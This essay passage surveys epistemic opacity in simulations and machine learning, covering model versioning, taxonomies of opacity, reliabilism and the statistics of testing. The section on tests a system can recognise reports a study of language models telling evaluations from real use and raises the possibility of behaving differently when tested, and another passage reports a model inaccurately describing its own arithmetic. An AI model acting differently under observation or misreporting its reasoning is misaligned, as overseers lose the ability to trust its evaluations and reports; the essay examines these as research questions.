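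*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found that none lets an outsider match a published safety evaluation to the model that is actually running. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. A technical solution already exists. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, and anyone can check later whether the code is the same.

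Users can check for changes by storing a set of requests and repeating them after every update. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding fresh requests too, and measuring how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. A change may be an improvement, so someone should inspect the cases where the versions differ. Comparing overall accuracy can miss these cases, since two versions that are each right on 90 per cent of requests can differ on up to 20 per cent of them. Testers also need to know how much a single version varies between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that in a well-known 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, outcomes from the same version differed between runs 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time.

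### Whether learning opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because engineers can't remove feedback and sensitivity without changing how networks learn. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable models from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

However, people can come to understand a process without removing the properties that made it hard to understand. Adding the two update rules of the two-weight network gives

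$$w_1 + w_2 \;\leftarrow\; (w_1 + w_2)\,\big(1 + \epsilon\,(1 - w_1w_2)\big)$$

With small initial weights and a small step size, the factor on the right is always positive, so the sum never changes sign. A positive sum leads to (1, 1) and a negative sum to (−1, −1). The network is as sensitive as before, but anyone can now predict where it will end up without following the steps.

Nobody has a rule this complete for a large network, but researchers do know useful regularities. One comes from the paper by He and colleagues that Stein and Raidl cite as evidence of sensitivity. In the type of network they studied, an unsuitable distribution of initial weights halved the average squared signal at every layer, leaving about a billionth of it after 30 layers. He and colleagues calculated how much wider the distribution had to be to keep the signal constant, and with the wider distribution, a 30-layer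 network that had failed to learn succeeded. Their calculation used only the distribution of the weights, not their individual values.

Similarly, Stein and Raidl cite a 2025 paper by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues on the difficulty of developing a theory of how weights change over time, but that paper also offers a partial solution. Gradient descent often overshoots and oscillates, as the coffee program did with 25-minute steps. Cohen's team averaged out the oscillations and derived an equation for the remaining path. The equation closely predicted the course of training in several kinds of network, but it applies only when every step uses the whole training set, which is rare in practice.

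Repeated training runs also have much in common. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of models with different seeds first become more alike, then diverge, and then slowly converge again, except in the smallest models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four small models with different seeds. Smaller models can also help predict how larger ones will perform. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, though it added that some abilities remained hard to predict.

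This evidence counts against a general claim of irreducibility, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that studying training at a coarser level may be promising. It is less useful to someone who wants to know about one particular model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs of a large model, identical except for the seed, all produced models that reasoned in Greek at about the same length, but their accuracy differed by 7.7 percentage points. Ginjala and colleagues could not have predicted from any known regularity which of their six versions would do badly on Common Voice, and they found out only by testing them.

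Finding regularities of this kind also requires comparing many runs, which is affordable mainly for small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs of language models to study the effects of the seed, but the largest model had 410 million weights. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can't repeat the run dozens of times to see how much the result depends on chance.

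## Whether machine learning adds a new kind, and whether any kind is permanent

Only trained models have weights that an algorithm found, so scale opacity and learning opacity look like two kinds that machine learning has added. Some philosophers divide opacity differently, and others think scientists had encountered every form of it long before they trained networks. Philosophers also disagree about whether better methods could eventually remove all opacity.

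### Eight sources, or three

Mann and colleagues distinguish eight sources of opacity in three groups and suggest remedies for each.

| Group | Source | One suggested remedy | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Simplified explanations | Technical or scale |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | Mapping the representations to human concepts | Scale |
| Analytical | Missing skills and knowledge | Education | Social |
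| Analytical | Missing tools | Visualization | None |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | More computing power, or a simpler model | None |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | Deference to experts | Social |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Reverse engineering | Social |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | Law | Social |

Missing tools and a lack of resources are useful additions to the list because they depend on the date and the budget. Rerunning HadCM3 with a different cloud scheme takes too long today but may take an afternoon on a later machine. The list has no separate category for learning opacity or mathematical opacity.

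Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, distinguish access, link and semantic opacity by what a person can't get at. Access opacity concerns the system itself, and they apply it separately to the training data, the training procedure and the finished model. Data can be opaque even when nobody hides them. For example, if a robot learns while moving around a city, nobody can establish afterwards which events shaped its behaviour. Link opacity concerns the phenomenon being studied. It occurs when a model predicts the phenomenon well but scientists can't learn from it about the phenomenon's causes, mechanisms or laws.

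Mann and colleagues leave link opacity off their list because they think it results from complexity combined with foreign representation, but one of Facchini and Termine's examples suggests that it can occur without either. In the example, a molecular biologist wants to know how certain mutations cause a disease. A small decision tree that splits on those mutations is neither complex nor foreign to her, but she learns no more about the mechanism from it than she would from a deep network.

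In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) also distinguishes three kinds of opacity, but sorts them by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is shallow if only the people affected don't know what the system does, standard if the analysts don't know either, and deep if the analysts can't possibly know. These lists conflict less than their lengths suggest, because one case can fit a kind on each list. For example, a bank that hides a simple credit score creates intentional concealment, access opacity and shallow opacity.

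### Diagnosing two systems

Mann and colleagues suggest using their list of sources of opacity by asking first whether someone is hiding the system, then whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If experts can understand it, the opacity probably comes from laypeople's lack of skills, knowledge or tools. Otherwise, only the sources that affect experts remain as possible explanations.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model, available only through its developer's interface, to summarize referral letters, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The answer to the first question is yes, because the developer conceals the weights and the training data. The second question is harder for the hospital to answer, because outside experts can't examine the model. The best evidence comes from open models of similar design, which experts can examine but still largely don't understand. Complexity,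 foreign representation and missing tools would therefore probably remain after disclosure. The hospital should still ask for disclosure first, because the developer could easily tell it which version wrote the summary and how often that version omits allergies in tests.

The answers differ for the climate model CESM2. Experts couldn't tell at first why it projected too much warming. Secrecy can't have been the cause, because anyone can download the code, and neither can foreign representation, because people wrote the cloud schemes in their own terms. That leaves complexity, dependence on colleagues and limited computing time, which fit what researchers needed to trace the fault.

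The list works less well for a modeller who wants to know how far CESM2's results are from the exact solution of its equations. She would have to classify her problem as complexity, for which Mann and colleagues recommend good programming practice, feature extraction and simplified explanations. None of these would let her estimate that distance. She needs numerical analysis for that, so the mathematical opacity that Kaminski, Resch and Küster single out should have its own entry in the list.

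Several of the eight sources overlap, as Mann and colleagues acknowledge. They class complexity as architectural but add that one could blame the limits of the human mind instead. A simpler model helps either way, so the choice makes no practical difference. The overlap matters more with a kludge, such as the line of code that resets negative humidity to zero. Someone who sees it only as complexity may delete it, while someone who also suspects lost knowledge will first look for the programmer who wrote it. The overlap matters most when a firm answers an investigator with 30 million pages. Better search software may be enough if the firm keeps bad records, but if it is hiding evidence, the investigator probably needs a court order.

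*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) divides opacity into two categories. Accidental opacity comes from avoidable conditions such as secrecy and poor documentation, and should be reduced. Per se opacity is intrinsic to some complex models, such as a network that finds abnormalities in chest X-rays, and should be managed rather than eliminated. This division is convenient, but its definitions already assume which opacity is permanent. The paper also treats the opacity of training as closely related to accidental opacity, although Stein and Raidl think some of it may be irreducible.

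### A calculator without human limits

Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone whose nature prevents her from knowing all its relevant elements. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, add a stronger level. A process is fundamentally opaque if no agent, whatever its nature, could ever know all the relevant elements. Without a clause about the agent's nature, their definitions of ordinary, essential and fundamental opacity are:

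$$O(p,X,t) \leftrightarrow \exists i\,\big(R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)\big)$$

$$O_e(p,X) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,\exists i\,\big(R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)\big)$$

$$O_f(p) \leftrightarrow \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,\big(R(i,X,t) \wedge \neg K(X,i,t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the process and *i* is a piece of information about it. *R* means that *i* is relevant to agent *X* at time *t*, and *K* means that *X* knows *i* at that time. The formulas replace "cannot know" with "never knows", which is easier to satisfy. If *X* covers only agents who exist, a weather forecast is fundamentally opaque as soon as the computer deletes its intermediate steps, because nobody will ever know them. The definition works as intended only if *X* also covers agents who might have existed.

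Boge and Grünke test whether opacity is contingent or fundamental by imagining a calculator who knows an algorithm's starting conditions, computes vastly faster than any human and can identify errors caused by hardware and software. This calculator is less powerful than the intelligence Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, to which nothing in the past or future would be uncertain. If the calculator could work through a process, the opacity is contingent, meaning that it depends on an agent's limits. They think there may be examples of fundamental opacity in physics. In Bohmian versions of quantum theory, a particle has an exact velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

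They apply the test to simulations for ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN. One program simulates a collision between protons and the resulting shower of particles, and another models how these particles pass through the detector. About a million lines of code can be relevant, and translation into machine code may multiply that by a hundred. Parts of the simulation follow from theory, while others are formulas that physicists fitted to measurements. It is very hard to predict what a given combination of choices will do. But the calculator could work through all of it, so this opacity is contingent.

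Physicists have also reduced it. The roughly 250,000 lines of code specific to ATLAS simulations come with about 70,000 lines of comments, and automatic tests check the components separately and together. Physicists also study how their models overlap. The calculations of the initial collision and the shower can both produce the same final particles, so a rule rejects some events to ensure that each configuration counts only once. Boge and Grünke conclude, against Humphreys and Lenhard, that people can understand a large simulation part by part. They suspect that this is easier in particle physics than in climate science, because particle physicists run controlled experiments and share a solid core theory. If so, their conclusion, like Newman's claim that good software design can avoid much opacity, may not apply to every field.

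According to Boge and Grünke, machine learning's method adds a further opacity. Scientists repeatedly intervene to tune a simulation, whereas a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights without their help, and the finished network contains no record of the steps. The network's size makes this worse. One physics network that Boge and Grünke discuss has five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives 300⁵ (about 2.4 trillion) paths through those layers. The calculator could still repeat the whole training from the data and the initial weights, so this opacity is also contingent.

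People can also learn about training without repeating every step. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information each layer of some small networks carried about the input and the correct answer. The layers first gained information about the answer and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. Boge and Grünke call this an impressive insight but not a general result about deep learning. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported that the loss of information about the input depended on the type of nonlinear step and did not occur with the most widely used type.

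### Knowing what a network has found

Boge and Grünke's test might give a different result for what they call model-opacity, which is ignorance of the underlying physics that makes a network's success possible. The calculator could compute everything the network does, but there may be no algorithm that leads from those computations to the right theory. Boge and Grünke speculate that model-opacity is fundamental but don't reach a final verdict.

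Their own historical example seems to count against this. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible light that hydrogen gives off:

$$\lambda = 364.6\ \text{nm} \times \frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

Balmer's formula gives 656.3 nanometres, a red line, for *n* = 3 and 486.1, a blue-green one, for *n* = 4. Balmer could do every calculation but could not explain why the formula worked. Boge and Grünke use this to show that model-opacity is older than computers. They connect it with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, the likelihood that scientists have not yet thought of some serious rivals to their current theories. But Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913, without an algorithm for finding theories. The lack of a guaranteed method shows only that people may fail to find an explanation, not that nobody could ever find one.

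Others are more confident that some opacity is permanent. Müller defines deep opacity as opacity that experts cannot remove even with their best efforts. He introduces it with questions from data protection, such as whether a dataset contains information about a particular person. Permanent opacity is plausible there, because a complete answer might have to cover what someone will infer from the data using methods not yet invented. It is less plausible for a narrower question, such as why a trained network produced a particular output.

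*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls any system based on neural networks opaque in practice and in principle. This is too broad, because one line of algebra predicts where training will end for the two-weight network.

### Opaque instruments before AI

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge argues that every level of opacity can occur without AI, using measuring instruments as his evidence. Even manufacturers understand only up to a point how their instruments work, and rely for the rest on rules of thumb, measurements and experience. Connecting components from different makers adds uncertainty. This can happen with only a few parts, so complexity doesn't fully explain the opacity.

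ATLAS physicists had to investigate part of their own detector in this way. After installing a new innermost layer in 2014, they used collisions from 2015 to find places where particles had interacted with its material. By comparing the data with simulations, they mapped the layer in enough detail to locate the capacitors on its surface. They could then reconstruct particle tracks with less uncertainty. Boge and Grünke regard research on how networks work as a continuation of this kind of effort.

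They also argue that simulation isn't the only method that justifies results in a way scientists can't follow. Richard Feynman admitted that he had never thoroughly understood Freeman Dyson's proofs for the diagrams Feynman had invented. But Dyson understood them, so this is social opacity and a poor match for a simulation that nobody can survey.

The comparison with instruments has a more serious weakness. ATLAS physicists had to find out exactly where the material in their new layer was, but they already knew its purpose because they had designed it to register charged particles. Nobody chooses which features of the data a trained network will represent. Boge accepts this point and regards ignorance of what a system has learned as a new dimension of opacity, though he thinks AI does not make opacity deeper, in the sense of harder for every possible agent to overcome.

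Even that has a precedent outside the laboratory, in truffle hunting. Hunters trained dogs for centuries without choosing or knowing which part of the smell the dogs would follow. In 1990 Thierry Talou and colleagues buried candidate substances and identified dimethyl sulphide as the one that attracted the animals. The physicists who removed mass from a network's data were testing for a cue in much the same way. Networks differ from the dogs because scientists now rely on them to make discoveries, and because the cue may be something nobody yet has a concept for.

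Boge and Grünke add that people can't converse with a machine or ask about the intuitions behind its discovery. They wrote this in 2019, and it is now easy to ask a language model how it reached an answer. But its reply may be wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, when it had actually used a different method.

### Changing how opaque a model is

Opacity need not be either present or absent. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that it comes in degrees, which modellers can alter. His example is a pendulum of length *L* at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where *g* is the strength of gravity:

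$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

He has a computer solve this equation numerically. For small swings, however, sin *θ* is almost equal to *θ*, and a pendulum released from the angle *θ*₀ then follows a simple formula:

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\;t\right)$$

Anyone who knows some calculus can derive this line by line. The modeller has used what she knows about small angles to replace an opaque process with a transparent one.

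Her approximation reduces accuracy. For swings of 10 degrees to either side, the pendulum takes only about 0.2 per cent longer than the formula predicts, but for swings of 90 degrees it takes 18 per cent longer. San Pedro recognizes this trade-off between opacity and uncertainty about the model. He also considers the objection that expert knowledge only moves the opacity from the computation to the expert. The objection seems wrong for the pendulum, because others can check the approximation, but it may be right for a cloud scheme that only a specialist can judge.

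His contrast between the two equations is a little too sharp. Mathematicians have had an exact solution for large swings, using elliptic functions, since the nineteenth century. Someone who has studied these functions will find the full equation hardly more opaque than the simple one. This supports his view that opacity depends on what people know and do.

San Pedro keeps Humphreys's idea that human nature sets a lower limit on the opacity of some processes. Calling opacity "permanent" can therefore mean either that some of it will always remain or that it will never decrease, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

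A model's opacity also depends on what people use it for. Facchini and Termine report that neuroscientists who study vision consider deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something that works roughly like a brain could see. An engineer checking the same network for faults might find it opaque.

Designers can also make it easy to see how a model relates to its target. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which water flowed between tanks that represented parts of a national economy. A student could turn a valve to raise taxes and watch spending fall. A digital program could solve the same equations faster, but someone would have to explain which number stood for what. Developers of a trained network often want only accurate predictions, in which case no one has tried to make its parts correspond to parts of the world.

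### Evidence and definitions

The number of kinds of opacity depends on what people sort by, so no experiment could show that there are eight instead of three. But researchers could test which list is more useful by giving several groups of engineers the same faulty systems and a different list each, then seeing which group finds working remedies soonest. Mann and colleagues say they still need to validate their suggestions with practitioners.

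Whether machine learning adds a new kind of opacity is partly a historical question. If scientists before computers regularly relied on instruments without knowing what those instruments responded to, then Boge and Grünke are right that machine learning continues an old practice. The case for a new kind is stronger if the only precedents are truffle dogs and a few laboratory accidents. Whether an old sort of ignorance counts as a new kind once it becomes far more common depends on how we define "kind".

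Claims that a kind of opacity is permanent are easier to refute than to confirm. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that involved those concepts. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and four players is a small sample, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what a network has found on its own. If researchers failed to translate another network's representations, that would show much less about whether its opacity is permanent, because a better tool might succeed later.

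Two questions about definitions would remain whatever the experiments showed. The first, raised by Beisbart, is whether the knower is the person alone or the person together with the machine. The second is whether the "relevant elements" of the process include the theory that explains a network's success. If they don't, Boge and Grünke's calculator could know everything relevant about any trained model, and no trained model would be fundamentally opaque.

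## Whether a track record can justify trust in an opaque method

Doctors and scientists have to decide whether to act on opaque results long before anyone knows whether the opacity is permanent. The usual defence for relying on them is that the method has worked so far. For example, people can see that a weather model's forecasts for tomorrow are usually about right without following its arithmetic. Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018, develops this defence into a theory of justification.

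### Justification without inspection

The theory adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while an unreliable one makes a good cup only by luck. Durán and Formanek apply the same reasoning to simulations, so that someone who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even though reliable simulations sometimes give wrong results.

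Nobody can follow every step of a long computation, so the evidence that a simulation is reliable has to come from sources such as tests, comparisons with other programs and past performance.

Goldman's theory has the awkward consequence that people can be justified in a belief without having any reason to think that the process behind it is reliable. A hospital that bought a sepsis alarm without testing it would be justified in believing its warnings if the alarm happened to work. Durán and Formanek avoid this by also requiring anyone who claims that a simulation is reliable to give reasons, which must themselves come from reliable sources. For example, a run of Schelling's segregation model is unreliable if the program that is supposed to scatter the squares at random doesn't do so. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

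### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They regard verification and validation as stronger evidence than expertise, which can be idiosyncratic, but don't try to measure the difference. In climate science, data are too scarce for thorough validation, so they say the justification comes largely from experts. This is a problem for their theory, because it then relies on one of its weaker sources in a field where people badly need assurance.

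Robustness analysis means checking whether different models give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared in 2010. One represented individual people and their contacts in detail, while the other divided the population into regions and assumed that people within each region mixed evenly. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, but the simpler simulation produced 5 to 10 per cent more infections. The agreement suggests that the timing did not depend on how either program represented contacts. It is weaker evidence about when a real epidemic in Italy would peak, because both programs started from the same conditions, and a mistake in those conditions could have shifted both peaks.

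*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". Its main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data and research papers for drugs that might treat a disease.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example from BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, data handling, testing, maintenance | Its search method had worked well in earlier applications |
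| Scientific practice | Expertise, and the use of established concepts and theories | It drew on known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication and checks by other scientists | Doctors asked whether its suggestion was safe for people with weak immune systems |

In 2020 the system helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A large British trial later found that 12 per cent of hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not. Durán fairly treats this as a success for the system. But the trial is what justifies giving patients the drug, and it would have been equally good evidence if researchers had chosen baricitinib at random. One good suggestion also doesn't show how often the system's suggestions are good.

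### A good score and no theory

Durán's best argument for considering more than technical performance relies on a classifier that performed well in tests. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so its success could not have come from memorizing photographs alone.

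Durán denies that this network was reliable in the relevant sense. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and nothing in the network connected facial features with any of these. He concludes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A reliable method has a propensity to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including untried ones.

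A simpler explanation for the high score is that the network may have been detecting smiles. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling faintly, while the criminals were not. Detecting that difference could have been enough to do well on photographs from the same sources. The test with random labels would not have exposed this, because randomizing the labels also breaks any connection between them and smiles.

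So a reliabilist can explain why a high score isn't always enough, but it is harder to say in advance what would be enough. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify how the indicators fit together or for what range of cases a model is reliable, and they leave this to be worked out for each application.

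### Presuming that software works

Beisbart argued in 2017 that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if they are justified in believing that the program works as intended. Symons and Alvarado object to presuming that it does. Their position, which Symons calls conservative in *Formal Approaches to the Ontology & Epistemology of Resilience Update 2018 Q4* (2018), requires evidence, good engineering and established theory before anyone trusts a simulation.

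The branching that Symons and Horner describe gives them a reason to be strict. A large simulation may follow a path through its code that it has never taken before, so its past successes are weaker evidence about its next run than they would be for a shop's till, which does much the same thing every day.

Symons and Alvarado's list of requirements is close to Durán's indicators. Both require someone to have shown that the software works, and both require more than a good score. They differ mainly over whether a strong result on one requirement can make up for a weak one on another. Durán says that no single indicator is all-or-nothing, whereas Symons and Alvarado seem to require all three of theirs. AlphaFold2, the network that predicts protein shapes, is well engineered and has plenty of evidence behind it, but its predictions don't follow from a theory of how proteins fold. A reliabilist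 can still accept them, but on a strict reading of Symons and Alvarado, scientists should hesitate to do so.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose a method has a fixed chance *p* of failing on any case, and that its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, this comes to 0.049. A method that failed once in every 100 cases would therefore get through 300 tests without a failure slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. A worse method would do so even less often. Statisticians express this by saying that the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For other numbers of tests, the bound is

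$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The 95 per cent is how often this procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular method is safe. That probability also depends on what people knew beforehand. Someone with good reason to suspect a fault should be less confident after the same 300 tests.

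A failure rate of 1 per cent may be fine for a spam filter, but it would mean 1,000 failures a year for an alarm that monitors 100,000 patients annually. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out that testing can't establish the reliability that aircraft need. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

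The tests also have to be independent. If a hospital tests an alarm on 30 readings from each of ten patients, it has 300 results. But if the alarm works on either all of a patient's readings or none of them, those results amount to only ten independent tests, and the bound rises to 26 per cent.

### Cases from a different population

The calculation applies only to cases drawn at random from the same population as the tests. A network might read every chest X-ray correctly except those of patients with pacemakers, which it always misreads. If one patient in 200 has a pacemaker, the network fails on 0.5 per cent of patients, and a random sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of including no one with a pacemaker. The testers would then correctly report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate for that population. On a heart ward where one patient in five has a pacemaker, the same network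 would fail on 20 per cent of patients.

Buijsman and Durán discuss a case from climate science. In 2018 Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a network to replace a computationally demanding part of a climate model. It was highly accurate in tests, but it failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, beyond the temperatures in its training data. This is a serious limit for a tool that people might use to study warming.

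According to scientists whom Buijsman and Durán quote, AlphaFold2 works so well because the library of known single-domain protein structures is essentially complete, so few new proteins of this kind differ much from those it was trained on. Even so, for a single chain of haemoglobin, it predicts a shape that the chain would never take without the iron-containing group it holds in nature.

People sometimes disagree about whether a method has failed. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched local doctors' judgement. He considers it to have been reliable only locally. But doctors in different countries follow different guidelines, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the program was wrong.

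### Tests that the system can recognize

Testing a system can change how it behaves, so its test results may not represent its behaviour in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and then switched on full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have been just as misleading, because every one would have sampled the same unusual behaviour. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment.

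Something similar may happen with language models without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but if it does, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Testers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, measure real use directly, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognized the test.

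### Rare failures that do great harm

A failure rate gives a fatal error the same weight as a trivial one. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine controlled by software. By early 1986 a clinic in Tyler, Texas, had used one to treat more than 500 patients over two years, a record that supports only an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the failure rate. Then an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the mistake within a few seconds. The software did not register the correction, and the machine gave the patient a massive overdose, from which he later died. The fault appeared only when somebody edited the settings quickly, and operators got faster with practice, so the mix of cases had been changing as well.

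Humphreys had given up on transparency and favoured a form of reliabilism, but he argued in a 2020 lecture that a single error can be serious enough for us to stop calling a method reliable, even if it barely changes the failure rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) responds to this objection and illustrates it with a face-recognition program that nearly always finds the right suspect but once identifies an innocent person.

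Durán replies with rules for revising trust after such an error. If the error doesn't recur under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck. If conditions have changed, for example because people now wear face masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or the program can handle masks. If a better indicator of reliability becomes available, they should switch to it. If nobody had thought of the relevant indicator, the community of users has to intervene. His example is NarxCare, a program that flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

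The rule about bad luck is less useful for trained models than it seems. A network with fixed weights usually gives the same wrong answer to the same image, so nearly all its errors will count as systematic. The other rules are sensible, but they mostly apply after somebody has been harmed. Durán accepts that the rules won't cover every case. He also thinks Humphreys comes close to demanding certainty, which no theory of justification can offer.

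### Models that people can read

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues more radically that people should not use an opaque model unless it is absolutely necessary, because even one false negative or false positive may be too many in a high-stakes decision. The best-known version of this argument is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends models whose form people can follow from the start, such as short lists of rules.

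Rudin says that interpretable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones when the data are structured and each variable means something, as with a person's age or number of previous arrests. Many people assume otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, which helped them notice and correct problems in the data.

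Her most striking example is a replacement for COMPAS, the program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules and found this one:

- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
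- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that people make mistakes filling in long questionnaires. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one. A test on cleaned data would not measure the harm from these errors.

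A judge also has to combine the score with other information. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission.

In her view, an approximate explanation of an opaque model is no substitute. A completely faithful explanation could replace the model, but if an explanation matches the model only 90 per cent of the time, the user can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

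Rudin's argument doesn't show that a readable model needs no track record. Nobody can tell from the three rules that young men are often rearrested, and her evidence that the rules match COMPAS is a record from one county. Being able to read the rules does give some idea of which cases the record covers. If police in another county start arresting people for much less serious offences, anyone who has read the rules can see that a count of prior offences will mean something different there.

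The argument is also weaker for images and text. A short list of rules cannot summarize a referral letter, for example. But Rudin says that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and that in 2018 she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model.

Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why reliabilism is not enough* that people who use machine learning tend to be reliabilists without realizing it, and that reliability can't supply the moral justification some decisions need. For example, a defendant might accept that a score is usually right and still be entitled to a reason for his own detention.

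### Evidence that links a model to its target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan agrees with neither side. In a paper on understanding from machine learning models, she argues that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model with the thing it is about. She compares a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. Nobody can fully follow either deep network, but doctors have studied for decades how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the first can add to what they understand. There is no comparable evidence connecting faces with sexual orientation, or with criminality, which Wu and Zhang tried to predict.

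Sullivan requires people to know at least roughly how a model works. Durán places at least some of her work with the theories that look for justification inside the algorithm, but Sullivan describes the missing evidence as mostly outside it. Tim Räz and Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022 that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, people can understand something with the help of a network they don't understand, but they can't explain it that way.

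Her argument concerns understanding, and people can trust a method without understanding anything new from it. But link evidence also matters for trust, because it helps to show how far a record extends, as with the climate network. In 2024 Tom Beucler and colleagues got networks of this type to work much better in warmer climates by changing their inputs. For instance, they replaced the absolute amount of water in the air with relative humidity, whose range barely changes with warming. They knew from physics which quantities would stay comparable, and didn't need to decipher the weights.

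Opacity can still hide which correlations a model relies on. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network for detecting skin cancer on photographs of the same moles with and without purple surgical ink. The ink raised the false-alarm rate for harmless moles from about 16 to 54 per cent. The evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer had not changed, but the network had also learned to respond to ink, probably because doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them.

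### How each kind of opacity affects the record

Secrecy can keep outsiders from seeing a method's track record. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. According to Rudin, the ratings described the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The company may have had good test results from ordinary days, but the public could not examine them. A reliabilist can say that the company, unlike the public, was in a position to judge its method.

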